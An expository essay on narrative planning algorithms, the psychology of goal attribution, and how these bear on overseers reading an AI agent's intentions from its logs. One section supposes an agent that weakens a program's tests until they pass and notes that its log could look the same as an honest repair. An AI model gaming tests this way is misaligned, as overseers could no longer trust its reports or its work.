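# Believable intentions in story planning and the legibility of AI agents' goals

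## Plans, intentions and the people who interpret them

Narrative planning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that constructs plots automatically. A narrative planner is a program that searches for a sequence of character actions that forms a story with a required outcome. For the story to work, an audience must also be able to see why the characters act as they do. Roboticists face a similar problem, since a person clearing a table beside a robot arm needs to know which object the arm is reaching for. Researchers in both fields have written formal accounts of how people read intentions from behaviour and have tested those accounts on human audiences. The accounts may now also be useful for overseeing language models that operate computers on people's behalf, because an overseer (a person or program that watches the model) must judge what the model is trying to do.

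### The planning problem

Story planners take their basic framework from general-purpose planning. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014) adopts the standard definition, in which a planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a model of how the world can change. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. The model lists the possible actions. Each has preconditions (facts that must hold before the action can happen) and effects (the facts it changes).

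Suppose a maid is in a study with a locked desk. The key is on the mantelpiece, a letter is inside the desk, and the goal is for the maid to hold the letter. Three actions are enough to achieve this goal.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | The key is on the mantelpiece | The maid holds the key |
| Unlock the desk | The maid holds the key; the desk is locked | The desk is unlocked |
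| Take the letter | The desk is unlocked; the letter is in the desk | The maid holds the letter |

A planner can solve this by working backwards from the goal. Only taking the letter achieves the goal, and that requires the desk to be unlocked. Only unlocking the desk meets that requirement, and that requires the key. The maid can take the key in the initial state, so the search ends. Many planners record each of these dependencies as a causal link, a note that one action is in the plan because a later one depends on its effect. The plan is sound if the initial state or an earlier action meets every precondition, and no other action undoes that condition before it is needed.

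The goal belongs to whoever posed the problem, and the maid's wishes play no part in it. If the required outcome were a burnt letter, and the only other person in the study were the man who treasures it, a planner could have him fetch the letter and burn it. The plan would be sound, but a reader would want to know why he did it. Riedl and Young therefore separate the author goal, which is the outcome the planner must bring about, from character goals, which the characters appear to want during some part of the story.

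### Why people see goals in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of mind on this habit of asking why. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance and compares it with two others. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what the thing is for, as when a person expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour set. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what beliefs the thing ought to have, given what it has been exposed to, and what desires it ought to have, then expects it to do whatever would rationally serve those desires.

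In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposed views on whether a thing that passes this test really has beliefs. Realists think having a belief is an objective internal fact, like carrying a virus, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett borrows from both. He holds that the patterns in behaviour are objective, but that only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern them, and that the strategy's success is the only confirmation available. On this view even a thermostat qualifies in a small way. So do some computers, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires, as Dennett says in a passage that the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011).

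*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view means for AI safety, concludes that people should stop arguing about whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information they have. This clears up some confusion, but several different sets of beliefs and desires may still fit everything a system has done so far and predict different behavior in a situation nobody has tried. An overseer can't choose between them by how well they have predicted the system's behavior up to now.

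Explaining action may also take more than beliefs and desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher of action Michael Bratman describes a desire-belief model, in which an intention consists only of certain desires and beliefs. He proposed a planning theory instead, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans that organise a person's activity over time. The maid may want the letter and also want to keep her job without being committed to acting on either desire. Once she intends to take the letter tonight, she stops weighing whether to do it, looks for a way, and drops arrangements that would interfere. Computer scientists adopted this belief-desire-intention view and built programs that store the three kinds of state separately. Commitment matters to an observer because it makes an agent's early steps informative about later ones.

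Bratman also distinguishes the effects a person intends from those the person merely expects. The maid may expect the old key to scratch the lock, but if it doesn't, she will not go back and scratch it herself. An observer who counted every foreseeable result of an action as a goal would credit her with goals she does not have.

People start to interpret movement by its goals before they can speak. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took a straight path they had never seen it take. Longer looking is the usual sign that an infant did not expect an event, so the infants were more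 surprised by the familiar jump, which no longer made sense as a way of reaching the large circle.

Csibra and Gergely explain the result by the principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable route to that goal that the real situation allows. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, restate the principle in terms of efficiency, so that actions serve goals by the most efficient means available. In both versions, the infant needs to consider only an obstacle, a movement and an end state, and doesn't need to know anything about minds. On their account, beliefs become necessary when someone acts on a mistake. If a man searches an empty cupboard for biscuits, his action is rational only in light of his belief that they are there. Csibra and Gergely hypothesize that infants reason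 about goals in this way before they attribute mental states, but concede that they cannot show that the infants were not attributing mental states all along.

Their later paper, *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007), separates two directions of inference. Someone watching a person busy in a kitchen may conclude that the person is making coffee, which is inference from action to goal. The watcher then expects the person to use water, heat and a cup, which is inference from goal to action. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) later based a separate measure of robot motion on each direction. If the person in the kitchen then reaches for a box of tea bags, the watcher can explain the reach by deciding that the goal was tea, or by supposing that the goal is still coffee and the person is wrong about what is in the box.

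### Inferring a goal by planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle of rational action into arithmetic. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly pauses, turns, and runs the other way. She may be erratic. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. What she did does not determine which, so an observer has to bring further assumptions. Baker and colleagues suppose that the observer has a model of how a roughly rational agent would plan, and runs it in reverse using Bayes' rule:

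P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The observer wants to know the left side, the probability of a goal given what the agent did and where. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to 1. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has acted.

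The middle term comes from ordinary forward planning. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step has a cost until the agent reaches its goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest path. Real agents don't always do this, so the model makes each action's probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the negative of the expected cost. As β falls, the agent goes from almost always taking the best step to wandering.

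The example of the maid shows how quickly such evidence can mount, even before she touches the letter. An observer might consider two goals, stealing the letter (prior 0.2) and dusting the study (0.8). The maid takes the key, which a thief would do with probability 0.9 and a duster with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.18 for theft and 0.08 for dusting, so theft is now about 69 per cent likely. She then unlocks the desk, with probability 0.9 for a thief and 0.05 for a duster, and theft rises to about 98 per cent.

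Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in anything like this way by showing 16 participants 99 short animations of a circle moving through a simple maze with three marked destinations. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several versions of the model. In one the agent kept a single goal throughout, in another it could change its goal, and in a third it could have a subgoal on the way. They also tested a simple rule based only on the latest move. The version with changeable goals predicted the ratings best, and it fit them most closely when the agent had a one-in-four chance of switching goals after each step.

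In some mazes the wall had a gap, but the circle went around the wall anyway. Participants took this unused path into account and gave a lower early rating to the destination more easily reached through the gap, because a circle heading there would have gone through it.

The experiment supports the model as a description of how people guess at goals, but it is much weaker evidence that their guesses are right. Participants were told that each circle was an intelligent alien moving toward a goal, and letters on the screen showed which goals were possible. Observers outside the laboratory get no such list, and Bayes' rule gives no probability to a goal they haven't considered. If the maid had come to slip a forged letter into the desk, she would take the same key and unlock the same desk, and an observer who had considered only theft and dusting would still be 98 per cent sure of theft.

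### Believable agents

The builders of artificial characters wanted audiences to see goals in their characters but had trouble producing the effect. Joseph Bates, who led the Oz project on interactive drama at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted agents that gave an illusion of life so that audiences could suspend their disbelief. *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994) sets out his aim and draws on Dennett and on the Disney animators' handbook *The Illusion of Life*.

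In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas (1999) describes a believable character as one that seems lifelike and acts in ways that make sense. Bugs Bunny is believable in this sense, though not at all realistic. Mateas warns that the term misleads newcomers, because it does not mean that an agent tells the truth or deserves trust. The Oz group's requirements for believability included personality, emotion and self-motivation. The last means that a character pursues its own drives whether or not anyone is interacting with it. Mateas considers an agent a success if the audience finds it believable, whereas most AI researchers of the time counted problems solved or measured how long a robot ran before it got into trouble.

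Phoebe Sengers, a member of the same group, studied how the illusion fails. Many agents of the 1990s consisted of separate behaviours, such as foraging or sleeping, and a mechanism that continually chose whichever suited the moment. Programmers could make each behaviour convincing, but Sengers complains in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004) that the agents switched abruptly from one brief behaviour to another. Viewers try to interpret each behaviour in light of the one before, and here they could find no connection. Sengers called the defect schizophrenia, admitting that the term was loaded, to draw a comparison with institutional psychiatry. Critics such as R. D. Laing had argued that clinicians made patients incomprehensible by treating them as bundles of symptoms. Riedl and Young point to the same defect in story planners that confuse author goals with character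 goals, because the characters then act erratically or seem to collude in an ending that none of them wants.

Sengers's remedy, in *Designing Comprehensible Agents* (1999), was to make comprehensibility a design aim from the start and have the agent give visible cues from which a viewer can make a story. Sengers built this into an architecture called the Expressivator. The remedy is sensible for a character but has a drawback for an overseer. Sengers notes that when viewers thought an agent's behaviours had nothing to do with one another, they were often right, so the jerky transitions gave them accurate information about the program. A cue that smooths over a transition can make the agent easier to follow without making viewers' stories about it any more accurate.

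### AI agents and three separate questions

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that acts through tools. Some of the text it produces is commands to run a search, open a file or start a program. Other software carries out each command and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished or someone stops it. The overseer usually has a log of the commands and results, often with the model's written reasoning in between.

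The same command can serve very different goals, so checking commands one at a time is not enough. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent opens the test file. It may be finding out what the program should do, or it may be about to weaken the tests until the program passes. An overseer who knew the agent's goal could tell which, and could partly predict what the agent would do on a task nobody was checking.

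People will attribute goals to a machine anyway. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) gives the example of someone saying that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* goes further and argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. That may well be true, but these models learn from vast amounts of writing in which people say what they want and why, so a model's fluent talk of intentions is weak evidence about what produced a given command.

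An agent's goals raise three separate questions. The first is whether the agent seems to have a goal, which researchers can answer by asking its audience. The second is whether an observer can infer a goal from the agent's behaviour. This depends on how well the behaviour distinguishes between candidate goals, and on which candidates the observer has thought of. The third is whether the inferred goal is the one that causes the behaviour. Agreement among observers cannot settle this, since they may all be making the same mistake. Researchers need other evidence, such as what the agent does when circumstances change and the rival goals require different actions.

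The answers differ in cases already described. The jumping circle seemed to have a goal, and infants could work out what it was, but the circle had no goal, because the experimenters had drawn its path. The maid with the forged letter does have a goal, but a careful observer confidently infers the wrong one. The agent with the failing tests might repair the program properly, and its log would then suggest that it aims at working software. But the log could be identical if the agent aimed only at passing tests and a proper repair happened to be the quickest way to pass them.

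## IPOCL: a story planner that requires a motive for every action

Riedl and Young named their planner IPOCL, short for Intent-Driven Partial Order Causal Link planner. Their case for building it starts with a king, a knight and a princess, who live in a castle with a tower. The human author wants a story that ends with the princess locked in the tower and the king dead. An ordinary planner can deliver this in two steps:

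1. The princess kills the king.
2. The princess locks herself in the tower.

The plan is sound, but a reader cannot say why the princess did either thing. In another two-step plan, the king locks the princess in the tower and the knight kills the king. Riedl and Young find this plan easier to follow because a reader can suppose that the princess upset the king and that the knight is avenging her. But neither fact is in the plan, and an ordinary planner has no grounds for preferring this plan to the first.

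### Author goals and character goals

The trouble comes from an assumption that is harmless in most planning research. Riedl's doctoral thesis (2004), which shares its title with the later joint paper, states it as an equation. If the agents who will carry out a plan are a₁ to aₙ, and G(a) is the set of goals that agent a holds at the start, then the goal of the whole problem is

G = G(a₁) ∪ G(a₂) ∪ … ∪ G(aₙ)

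The agents want the outcome and cooperate to bring it about. This suits a team of delivery robots, but in the castle it would mean that the king and the princess are working together towards his death and her imprisonment.

A planner that assumes characters share the author goal can make them look as if they are colluding. For example, it might have the king hand the knight the sword that the knight will use to kill him. Riedl and Young drop this assumption, so no character ever has to want any part of the author goal. Character goals can also come and go during the story. A king who decides to punish the princess for refusing to marry him did not have that goal at the beginning and need not still have it at the end.

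*An Intent-Driven Planner for Multi-Agent Story Generation* (Riedl and Young, 2004), the first paper on IPOCL, describes earlier systems that favored either the characters' goals or the author's at the expense of the other. Tale-Spin, from the 1970s, worked out what each character would do to satisfy its own needs and let the plot emerge from those actions, so an author who chose the characters' goals carelessly got a badly structured story. Universe, which planned soap-opera plots in the 1980s, picked events that served storytelling aims such as keeping lovers apart, whether or not the characters had any reason to take part. Like Universe, IPOCL uses one planner to control the whole plot, but it also has to find a reason for what each character does.

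### Partial-order planning

IPOCL extends a family of programs called partial-order causal link planners. A planner of this kind does not write the story from beginning to end. It starts with an almost empty plan, looks for reasons why the plan cannot yet count as a solution, and deals with them one at a time. At any stage the plan has four parts, written ⟨S, B, O, L⟩:

- S is the set of steps, the actions in the plan so far.
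- B is the set of bindings, which say who or what fills each role in an action (that the killer is the knight, for example).
- O is the set of orderings, each of which puts one step before another.
- L is the set of causal links between steps.

In planning research, a flaw is a reason to reject a plan. One kind of flaw is an open condition, which is a precondition, or a part of the outcome, that nothing in the plan yet provides. The planner repairs it by adding a causal link from the initial state, an existing step, or a new step. The preconditions of a new step become open conditions too.

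A causal threat arises when a step could undo a condition after another step has produced it and before a third has used it. In the maid example, a butler might relock the desk after the maid unlocks it and before she takes the letter. The planner can repair this by placing the butler's action before she unlocks the desk or after she takes the letter. It leaves steps unordered unless they need to be ordered, so its plans are partial orders.

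Most flaws have several possible repairs. The planner tries one, and if this leads to a flaw it cannot repair, it goes back and tries another. It stops when no flaws are left. The princess's two-step plan has none, so an ordinary planner that found it would stop there.

### What IPOCL adds

IPOCL requires each action's definition to name its actors, the characters who perform it on purpose. A killing has one actor and a wedding has two, who each need a reason, though their reasons may differ. The definition can also mark the action as a happening, which needs no motive. Happenings include accidents, forces of nature such as a meteor strike, and involuntary reactions such as falling in love.

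An action can also have an effect of the form intends(a, g), where a is a character and g is a condition. Riedl and Young take this to mean that a could reasonably adopt g as a goal in response to the action. If a king orders a loyal knight to fetch him a lamp, one effect is intends(knight, the king has the lamp). The planner need not have the knight act on this intention. Intentions can be effects of actions but not preconditions. If a wedding required each partner to intend to be married, the planner could not produce a story in which someone marries to take revenge on a third person.

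The planner uses this information to build frames of commitment. Riedl and Young define a frame as ⟨S′, P, a, g, s⟩, where P is the plan, a is a character, g is that character's goal, and S′ is a set of steps from P that all have a as an actor. The step s comes after all the others in S′ and has g as one of its effects. Each frame also needs a motivating step, which comes before everything in S′ and has the effect intends(a, g). The initial state can replace this step if the author declares that the character has the goal from the start.

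Haslum (2014), in *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning*, objects that this definition is too permissive, because it requires only that the other steps come before the final one. If the king strolled in the garden and then locked up the princess, the stroll could count as part of his plan to punish her. The algorithm is stricter and admits a step only if it helps bring about the final one, either by providing something that a later step in the frame requires or by getting another character to provide it. Haslum adds this requirement to the definition.

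In a complete IPOCL plan, every precondition has a source in the plan, no causal threats remain, and every step that is not a happening belongs to at least one frame. The definition in the 2004 paper did not exempt happenings.

To meet the last condition, the planner has to look for new kinds of flaws. If nothing has caused a character to adopt the goal of a frame, the frame has an open motivation flaw, and the planner must find or add a motivating step. An action that belongs to no frame is an orphan. The planner cannot repair an orphan directly, but a frame may adopt it later. An intent flaw occurs when the planner must decide whether a frame should adopt a particular action. An intentional threat occurs when a character has two contradictory goals. The planner then puts all the actions for one goal before all the actions for the other.

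### The algorithm at work on the castle story

Riedl and Young also give a five-step story with the same ending, in which the princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes to the princess, she refuses, the king locks her in the tower, and the knight kills the king. Riedl and Young do not trace how IPOCL would construct this story, but the following definitions, modelled on those they wrote for a story about Aladdin, are enough to show how it could.

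| Action | Actor | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in love | None needed (happening) | The princess and the knight are alive | They love each other; the princess intends to choose the knight over the king |
| Propose | King | The king is alive | The princess has an offer from the king |
| Refuse | Princess | The princess has an offer from the king | She has chosen the knight over the king; the king intends her to be in the tower |
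| Lock up | King | The king is alive; the knight loves the princess | The princess is in the tower; the knight intends the king to be dead |
| Kill | Knight | The knight and the king are alive | The king is dead |

All three characters are alive in the initial state, and the king already intends to make the princess an offer. The action of locking her up requires that the knight love her, but only because her imprisonment would otherwise give the knight no reason to kill. A fuller set of definitions would include a version of the action for a prisoner whom nobody loves.

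The planner begins with two open conditions, one for each part of the outcome, and could proceed as follows.

1. **Open condition: the princess is in the tower.** The planner adds the king locking her up. It must also find a reason for him to do so, and it picks one of the action's effects, that she is in the tower, as his goal. This creates a frame with an open motivation flaw, because nothing has made him want this. The knight's love for the princess becomes an open condition.
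2. **Open condition: the king is dead.** The planner adds the knight killing him and makes the king's death the knight's goal. This frame has an open motivation flaw too. There is also a causal threat, since the king must be alive to lock anyone up, so the planner places the killing after the imprisonment.
3. **Open motivation: the knight wants the king dead.** Locking up the princess already has this effect. The planner uses it as the motivating step and adds no new action.
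4. **Open motivation: the king wants the princess in the tower.** The planner adds her refusal, which gives him this goal. As her own goal it picks choosing the knight over the king, and this needs a cause as well. She also needs an offer to refuse.
5. **Open motivation: the princess wants to choose the knight.** The planner adds falling in love, which is a happening and needs no frame. It also provides the knight's love, the condition left open in step 1.
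6. **Open condition: the princess has an offer from the king.** The planner adds the proposal and makes the offer itself the king's goal, in a second frame. The initial state supplies the motive.

The plan is now complete. It does not determine whether the proposal or the falling in love comes first, so the story could open with either.

If the definitions also allowed the princess to kill the king and lock herself in the tower, IPOCL could try the two-step plan and give her a frame for each action. But nothing in this example would make her want either outcome, so both open motivation flaws would remain and the planner would have to try a different plan. An author could avoid this by declaring both wishes in the initial state. IPOCL would then accept the two-step plan, although a reader would still wonder where the wishes came from.

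The planner chooses each action before it gives the character a motive for it. It has the knight kill the king because the author goal requires a dead king, and then it gives the knight a motive. A reader who concludes that the knight is avenging the princess has correctly inferred the goal in the knight's frame, but the planner included the killing to satisfy the author goal, which is somewhat like a hidden objective here.

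IPOCL can also pick strange motives. In step 1, it could have picked the other effect as the king's goal, so that he locks up the princess to make the knight want to kill him. IPOCL has no rule against this. The attempt would fail only because no action in the table could give the king that goal.

### Actions that serve a larger plan

No character in the castle story takes two steps towards the same goal, so intent flaws never arise. Riedl and Young illustrate these flaws with a story in which the author goal is for the President to be corrupt. The planner adds a villain who bribes the President. The bribe also gives the villain control over the President, and the planner picks that control as the villain's goal.

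The villain needs money for the bribe, so the planner has a hero hand it over, and explains the hero's behaviour by having the villain coerce him. The coercion is an orphan at first, but because it gets the villain the money for the bribe, the planner can add it to the villain's existing frame. In Riedl's thesis, the planner then has the hero steal the money from a bank. It also has the villain threaten the hero, which makes the coercion possible. The finished story has five actions but two character goals, one for the villain and one for the hero.

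One action can also serve two goals. Suppose a man plans to shoot a deer and to rob a bank. He may load his gun for the deer, for the robbery or for both, and the planner has to decide which. Even if the plan records that he loads it only for the deer, he may already have decided on the robbery, so the audience may think he is loading it for the bank. Riedl concedes that the algorithm cannot prevent this. Riedl suggests placing each motivating step as close as possible to the actions it explains. This should help, but a complete plan still does not guarantee that the audience will infer the goals recorded in it.

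### Why a motive is a condition of a finished plan

Riedl and Young considered two simpler remedies for the princess's two-step plan. An author could change the story world so that princesses cannot kill kings and nobody can lock themselves in a tower. But this would also rule out good stories, such as one in which a princess justifiably kills a king who is trying to harm her, or locks herself in a tower to escape danger.

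Riedl and Young changed the definition of a complete plan, so that the planner has to keep adding events until every action has a motive. They could instead have kept the ordinary planner and given it a heuristic, a scoring rule for choosing which unfinished plans to work on first. A heuristic that favoured motivated characters would make the planner more likely to find the five-step story. But if the planner completed the two-step plan first, it would still stop there, because that plan would still count as a solution.

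Their argument is convincing, but the condition guarantees only that each action has some motive. To get sensible motives, they returned to a heuristic. For the Aladdin story, which they later tested on readers, they listed the goals that each character might plausibly have. The planner penalized a plan 5,000 points for each goal not on the list, but only one point for each action or flaw. For example, the list did not include the king wanting the woman he loves dead. Much of the believability therefore came from the people who wrote the list and decided which events lead to which intentions.

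The condition also adds a lot of computation. Whenever the planner adds an action, it must choose one of the action's effects as a goal for each actor, or choose none for the time being. For an action with e effects, a actors and b ways to fill its roles, the planner has up to b(e + 1)ᵃ options. The Aladdin story must end with a wedding, which has six effects, two actors and two possible locations, so the first flaw alone has 2 × 7² = 98 options. IPOCL generated more than 1.8 million partial plans and took about 12.3 hours to produce the story, though about 11.6 of those hours went to reclaiming computer memory. Without the list of plausible goals, it ran out of memory before it finished.

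Haslum found a much faster way to meet the same requirement, by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary planner could solve it. The method splits each action into several versions, one for each reason a character might have for performing it. In one version, for instance, the knight slays the dragon because he wants the king to have the lamp. The planner can use this version only if the knight already has that intention. Unless the action achieves the goal by itself, the knight must use its result in a later action towards the same goal, and the story cannot count as finished until he does.

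With the problem in this form, an off-the-shelf planner produced an Aladdin story in about 45 seconds. A somewhat larger version took nearly half an hour, so long stories are still difficult to plan with this method. But the method shows that a planner can enforce motives through ordinary preconditions and goals, without a special component for reasoning about minds.

Researchers can also apply the requirement to a finished plan, whether a person or a program wrote it. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025), language models write story plans and a logic solver checks whether the characters' actions are intentional in this sense.

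### Characters who always succeed

Riedl and Young acknowledge that IPOCL is weak at detecting conflicts between a character's goals. It detects when one goal is the direct opposite of another, but it could miss the conflict if a knight resolves both to serve the king for life and to leave the castle for ever.

Haslum points out that IPOCL also requires the character who holds a goal to perform the action that achieves it. A character can get others to help along the way, as the villain did with the money, but cannot delegate the goal. In the Aladdin problem, the king cannot order Aladdin to make Jasmine love him, because Aladdin would have to pass the order on to a genie.

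The most serious limit is that no character can fail to reach a goal. Every action that is not a happening must belong to a frame, and every frame must end with its goal achieved. IPOCL therefore cannot produce a story in which a hero defeats a villain, or one in which somebody tries and gives up. The closest it can come to a defeat is a story in which the villain succeeds first and the hero later.

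Even the castle story has this problem. Most readers would assume the king proposes because he wants to marry the princess, but IPOCL cannot give him that goal because he never marries her. At most, it can give him the goal of her having his offer, which he achieves by making it.

Riedl's thesis traces the limit to the backward search. The planner starts from the final step of a plan and adds each earlier step because a later one needs it. It therefore cannot produce just the first half of a plan that a character then abandons, because it would have to produce the second half first. Riedl and Young think a planner working forwards might avoid this, but expect it would generate far too many intentions. An author can also require the story to pass through certain situations, such as a rich man becoming poor before he is rich again, but must then know in advance roughly what will go wrong.

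People often infer a goal from a failed attempt. Someone who tugs at a locked door, for example, probably wants to get in. IPOCL could explain the tug only by giving the person a goal that the tug achieves, such as rattling the door. Sabre, a later planner, can explain it as an attempt to get in, because it evaluates an action by what the character believes it will lead to.

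## Sabre: motives judged by what each character believes

Later planners loosened IPOCL's rule that characters must achieve every goal they are given. CPOCL and Glaive accept an action if it belongs to a workable plan, even if the character never completes that plan. Sabre loosens the rule further by requiring only that the plan would work if the character's beliefs were true.

### Plans that nobody finishes

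In *CPOCL*, Ware and Young (2011) explain the first change with a story in which Abe and Bob both want to marry Cat, and Bob has an engagement ring. The author goal is for Abe and Cat to be married. A man needs the ring to propose, and a proposal makes the other person fall in love and want the marriage. An ordinary planner would have Bob give Abe the ring. IPOCL finds no story, because the two men cannot both succeed.

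CPOCL finds a plan in which Bob loses the ring and Abe finds it, proposes to Cat and marries her. The plan also contains Bob's proposal and wedding, but the planner marks them as non-executed, meaning that Bob intends them but they never happen. Executed steps cannot depend on non-executed ones, so the events that do happen still fit together. Bob's wedding would leave Cat no longer single, which threatens Abe's wedding. IPOCL would treat that threat as a flaw to repair, but CPOCL keeps it as a record of the conflict between the two men.

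CPOCL builds plans in much the same way as IPOCL and is too slow to use in a running game. *Glaive* (Ware and Young, 2014) switched to a planner that searches forwards from the initial state. Its example is a simplified *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Indiana Jones knows where the Ark is buried and wants the US Army to have it. The Nazis are armed and want to open it, which will kill them. The story's author wants the army to have the Ark and the Nazis to be dead. In the solution, Jones digs up the Ark and the Nazis take it from him at gunpoint, open it and die. The army then takes it from their bodies.

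Jones never hands over the Ark, so the planner needs another explanation for why he dug it up. Glaive uses other branches of its search. In one, Jones digs up the Ark and gives it to the army, which is what he wants. That branch contains a complete plan that begins with the digging, although it is not a solution because the Nazis survive. Glaive then counts the digging as explained in every branch that continues from it, including the one in which he is robbed.

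Riedl and Young had expected a forward planner to generate far too many intentions. Glaive avoids this by computing in advance which actions could contribute to each character's goals and ignoring the rest. It solved the Aladdin problem in 64 milliseconds without a hand-written list of plausible goals, while IPOCL had needed more than 12 hours. Glaive failed on two of the eight test problems.

A workable plan is a low standard, though. In *Intentionality and Conflict in The Best Laid Plans Interactive Narrative Virtual Environment*, Ware and Young (2016) used Glaive to control the characters in a game. One was a town guard with no money who wanted food and wanted criminals dead. At the start of every story he walked to the tavern, stole food, ate it, and killed himself because he was now a criminal. Every action served one of his goals. The designers stopped him from entering the tavern,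 and suggested that a better solution might be to rank a character's goals.

### Plans that rest on a mistake

Glaive has no general way to represent what characters believe. It evaluates their plans by the true state of the world, so it cannot explain an action that makes sense only because a character believes something false. The *Raiders* story therefore had to include knowledge of the Ark's location as a special kind of fact.

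*Sabre* (Ware and Siler, 2021) describes a planner in which every character has a full set of beliefs about the world, some of which may be false. The planner replaces goals with utility functions, which assign a number to each state of the world. Each character acts to raise its own utility, and the author has a utility function in place of the author goal.

In Ware and Siler's main example, Tom is at his cottage with one coin and needs medicine for his grandmother. A merchant at the market sells medicine and a sword for one coin each. An armed guard, also at the market, wants to punish criminals. A bandit at a nearby camp has a sword and a coin and wants more valuables. The cottage, market and camp all connect to a crossroads. The author's utility is 2 if Tom is home with the medicine, 1 if he is dead, and 0 otherwise. The merchant's utility is 0 if she is a criminal and otherwise equals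 the number of coins she has. A utility function like the merchant's would have prevented the problem with the hungry guard.

### The definition of an explained action

The definition needs three pieces of notation:

- β(c, s) is the state that character c believes the world to be in when it is really in state s.
- α(a₁…aₙ, s) is the state that results from taking actions a₁ to aₙ in order, starting from s. If one of the actions is impossible, there is no such state.
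- u(c, s) is c's utility in state s.

Action a₁ is explained for character c in state s if all five of these conditions hold.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a sequence a₁, …, aₙ with n ≥ 1 | There is a plan that starts with the action |
| 2 | α(a₁…aₙ, β(c, s)) exists | The character believes the plan is possible |
| 3 | u(c, α(a₁…aₙ, β(c, s))) > u(c, β(c, s)) | The character expects to be better off at the end of it |
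| 4 | For every i > 1, aᵢ is explained in α(a₁…aᵢ₋₁, β(c, s)) | The later actions make sense too, for everyone who has to agree to them |
| 5 | No strict subsequence of a₁…aₙ meets these conditions with the same or higher utility | The plan has no unnecessary steps |

The action must pass this test for each of its consenting characters, Sabre's term for IPOCL's actors. In a purchase, these are the buyer and the seller. Happenings have no consenting characters and, as in IPOCL, need no explanation.

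A story a₁…aₙ that begins in the true initial state s₀ is a solution if it meets four conditions:

1. α(a₁…aₙ, s₀) exists, so the events really can happen in that order.
2. u(author, α(a₁…aₙ, s₀)) > u(author, s₀), so the story raises the author's utility.
3. Each aᵢ is explained in α(a₁…aᵢ₋₁, s₀), the state just before it happens.
4. No strict subsequence of a₁…aₙ meets these conditions, so the story has no unnecessary events.

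The story as a whole therefore has to work in the story's actual world, while each character's plan only has to work according to what that character believes.

### Tom goes to market

Suppose Tom's utility rises only when he is back at the cottage with the medicine. He can plan to walk to the crossroads and on to the market, buy the medicine, and walk home the same way. He believes all five actions are possible and will leave him better off. Condition 5 rules out a plan in which he first goes to the market and back without buying anything, because that trip achieves nothing.

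Condition 4 requires the merchant to have a reason to sell. At the start she has none, because she does not believe Tom has any money. But in this story world, characters in the same place can see what the others have. Tom can predict that the merchant will see his coin when he arrives and will then expect to be one coin richer if she sells. That explains her part in the purchase, and therefore also his first step towards the market. He can't plan on her giving him the medicine, because a gift would not raise her utility.

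Suppose the merchant has already sold the medicine to someone who has left the area, and Tom doesn't know. His trip will fail, but it is still explained, because conditions 2 and 3 depend only on β(Tom, s), in which the medicine is still for sale. Glaive could not explain the trip, since no branch of its search would end with Tom getting the medicine. When Tom reaches the market and sees that the medicine is gone, his beliefs change and the plan can no longer explain anything he does. Sabre could then have him walk home only if that served a new plan, because returning empty-handed would not raise his utility.

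The definition is also lenient about how sensible a plan is, so an action can be explained in Sabre's sense and still look foolish to a reader. Suppose Tom knows that the bandit is waiting at the crossroads with her sword. His five-step plan is still possible if she does nothing, and Sabre would accept his decision to walk straight towards her, however unlikely that is. The plan also doesn't have to be the best one he could think of.

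### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Each action in Sabre has an observation rule that determines who sees it. If the bandit kills Tom at the crossroads, everyone there knows that he is dead, while the guard at the market still believes he is alive. The planner also uses triggers, events that happen automatically whenever their preconditions hold. A trigger lets the merchant see Tom's coin. Characters can also see events they thought were impossible. If the guard believes the bandit is dead and then sees her attack Tom, he first corrects his beliefs so that the attack is possible, and then updates them with its results.

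Tom's plan depends on a nested belief, since he has to work out what the merchant will believe once he arrives. Shirvani, Ware and Farrell (2017) had already represented such beliefs in *A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning* by giving every state one pointer for each character, leading to the state which that character believes to be real. To find what Tom thinks the merchant believes, the planner follows Tom's pointer and then the merchant's pointer from there. A pointer can lead back to the state it started from, so a finite network can represent an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

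Shirvani and colleagues show how this makes deception possible in a version of *Treasure Island*. Jim Hawkins needs Long John Silver to sail him to the island, but Silver does not believe that the treasure exists. Hawkins spreads a rumour that it is buried there. Silver can now plan to sail to the island, let Hawkins dig up the treasure, and take it from him. Hawkins gets the treasure in the end, but Silver's plan still explains why he sailed. Hawkins's reason for spreading the rumour depends on predicting what Silver will believe and then do.

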